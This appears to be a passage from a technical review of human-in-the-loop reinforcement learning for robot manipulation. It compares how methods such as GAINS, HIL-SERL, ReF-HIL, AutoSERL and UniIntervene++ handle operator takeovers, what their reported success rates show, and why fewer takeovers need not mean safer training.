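Learning from the timing of takeovers works best if people are consistent. *GAINS* measured this consistency by having two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would take over. More than half of their takeovers varied by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second to travel 33 centimetres. The operators were rewatching the same recordings, so live supervision could well be less consistent.

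As a result, the same action may lead to a penalty on one attempt and not on the next. GAINS estimates the range of possible returns instead of only the average. Before acting, the robot considers several actions and picks the one with the best results in the lower part of that range. Suppose one action could return −1, −1, 10 or 10, and another 2, 3, 4 or 5. The first has the higher average, 4.5 against 3.5, but its lower half averages −1, compared with 2.5 for the second, so the robot chooses the second. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly on the USB task, perhaps because the operator could not see the plug well enough to step in at the right time.

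Mo and colleagues deal with poor corrections by treating each takeover as a comparison in which the person's action is preferred to the one the robot proposed. The policy moves towards the person's action and away from the robot's proposal, and a learned weight controls how strongly. The weight follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the estimated values of the person's action and the robot's current choice in place of the clips' total rewards. If these values are 0.8 and 0.3, the weight is 0.62. If the robot later finds an action with an estimated value 0.5 higher than the person's, the weight falls to 0.38. The robot also keeps learning from a reward for success.

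In one test, where the task was to move a sandbag, the operator moved the arm away from danger during takeovers but no longer guided it towards the goal. Success fell from 68% to 52% with this method, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, which relies more on copying the corrections. The robot can therefore still learn something from takeovers that only avoid danger, but it learns much more when they also guide it towards the goal.

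### The same method in other laboratories

Several 2026 studies compared HIL-SERL with their own methods, and its results varied widely. The least favourable came from *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on five tasks, including inserting a plug and routing cables.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, who developed it | 12 | 100% on each |
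| Liu et al. | 6 | 100% on each |
| *UniIntervene++* | 5 | 83.7% on average |
| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 98%, 36% and 16% |
| Luo and colleagues, who developed ReF-HIL | 5 | 0% to 16.7% |

Differences between the tasks explain part of this. Liu et al. reached 100% success on plug insertion after eight minutes, but the arm already held the plug and every attempt began in the same position. In the ReF-HIL study, where HIL-SERL never succeeded, the arm started from varying positions and had to pick the plug up from the table first.

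Training time probably matters too. ReF-HIL took 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success, and HIL-SERL might have caught up with more training. Researchers presenting a rival method reported all of HIL-SERL's low scores, and they had less reason to tune it carefully. HIL-SERL did achieve near-perfect results, but other groups cannot count on repeating them with a new task and a new operator.

ReF-HIL ended with success rates of 92% to 100%. It uses successful human experience to keep the algorithm from undervaluing similar actions. It also limits the policy to actions near those that people have taken, but within that limit the policy doesn't have to imitate them. On the cable task, a version that penalised departures from a policy learned from human data reached only 45% success after 70 minutes, compared with 90% for the full method. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference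 fits the other evidence that copying people holds the robot back once it has learned the basics.

### Replacing the operator

Taking over is tiring. *UniIntervene++* reports that when robot arms were trained with HIL-SERL on five tasks, the operator controlled 54% of all steps, and 77% in the towel-folding task.

AutoSERL, a system by Liu et al., replaces the operator's corrections with rules built around one demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, a program guides it back, but only to a point further along the path. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the program stops intervening.

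The arm then succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks. The table shows how long it trained to reach that level.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Insert a power plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
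| Open a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

In one test, the trained policy took 54 steps and the demonstration took 99, so the arm did more than repeat what it had seen. But a person still has to give the demonstration, mark two recovery points on it and label each attempt as a success or failure.

One demonstration also can't cover every kind of failure. *UniIntervene++* reports a test of AutoSERL in which the robot arm closed its gripper without catching a ring. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the arm continued without the ring. Across the paper's five tasks, AutoSERL succeeded in 73.7% of trials and still needed a person to control 14.3% of the training steps.

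*UniIntervene++* adds a program written for each task, which can reopen the gripper and try again. A scheduler learns when to use this program, when to guide the arm towards a demonstration and when to let the policy control the arm. The scheduler regularly runs the policy without help to test how much it has learned. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

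Human control fell to 0.77% of training steps, or about 28 seconds in an hour of robot movement. The trained arms succeeded in 89.7% of trials, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL, a difference of 18 successes in 300 trials. But people and programs together still controlled 56% of the training steps, and without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tried this. Much of the operator's work had therefore moved to whoever wrote the program. A person also had to remain available to stop the robot, mostly early in training, and the 0.77% does not include time spent watching.

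### Fewer takeovers do not mean fewer accidents

People take over robots for many reasons, so a falling takeover rate is not always a sign of safer learning, though studies often present it as one. Liu et al. list three situations in which HIL-SERL needs an operator: the arm hovers in one place, moves away from its target, or risks hitting an obstacle. Only the last is mainly about safety. A falling rate can also mean that the operator has become less attentive or more tolerant.

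The real-robot results of OHP-RL, ReF-HIL, AutoSERL and UniIntervene++, like the main results of HIL-SERL, cover success, time and the amount of help, but not collisions or near misses. HIL-SERL does report that the assembled motherboard later started up as a working computer, so training had not ruined the delicate parts. It also used a controller that limits the arm's movements during contact, which would have reduced the risk whatever the operator did. RLIF explicitly leaves the safety of exploration to future work.

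*GAINS* offers more direct evidence, from simulation. It counts a violation whenever the arm leaves its workspace, moves too fast or collides with itself. On a task of pushing boxes into place, the finished policy succeeded 94% of the time without any violations. Without the cautious choice of actions, the arm had an average of 28 more violations during training, over three runs, and succeeded less often.

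The researchers also tried going back to a standard learning rule that limits the effect of large, rare rewards. The arm then committed fewer violations, but its success rate fell by 30.7% because it had become too cautious to finish the task.

These counts come only from the simulator. The GAINS researchers did not allow violations on the real arms, so the operator had to step in before one occurred. The real-robot results again cover only success, time and takeovers.
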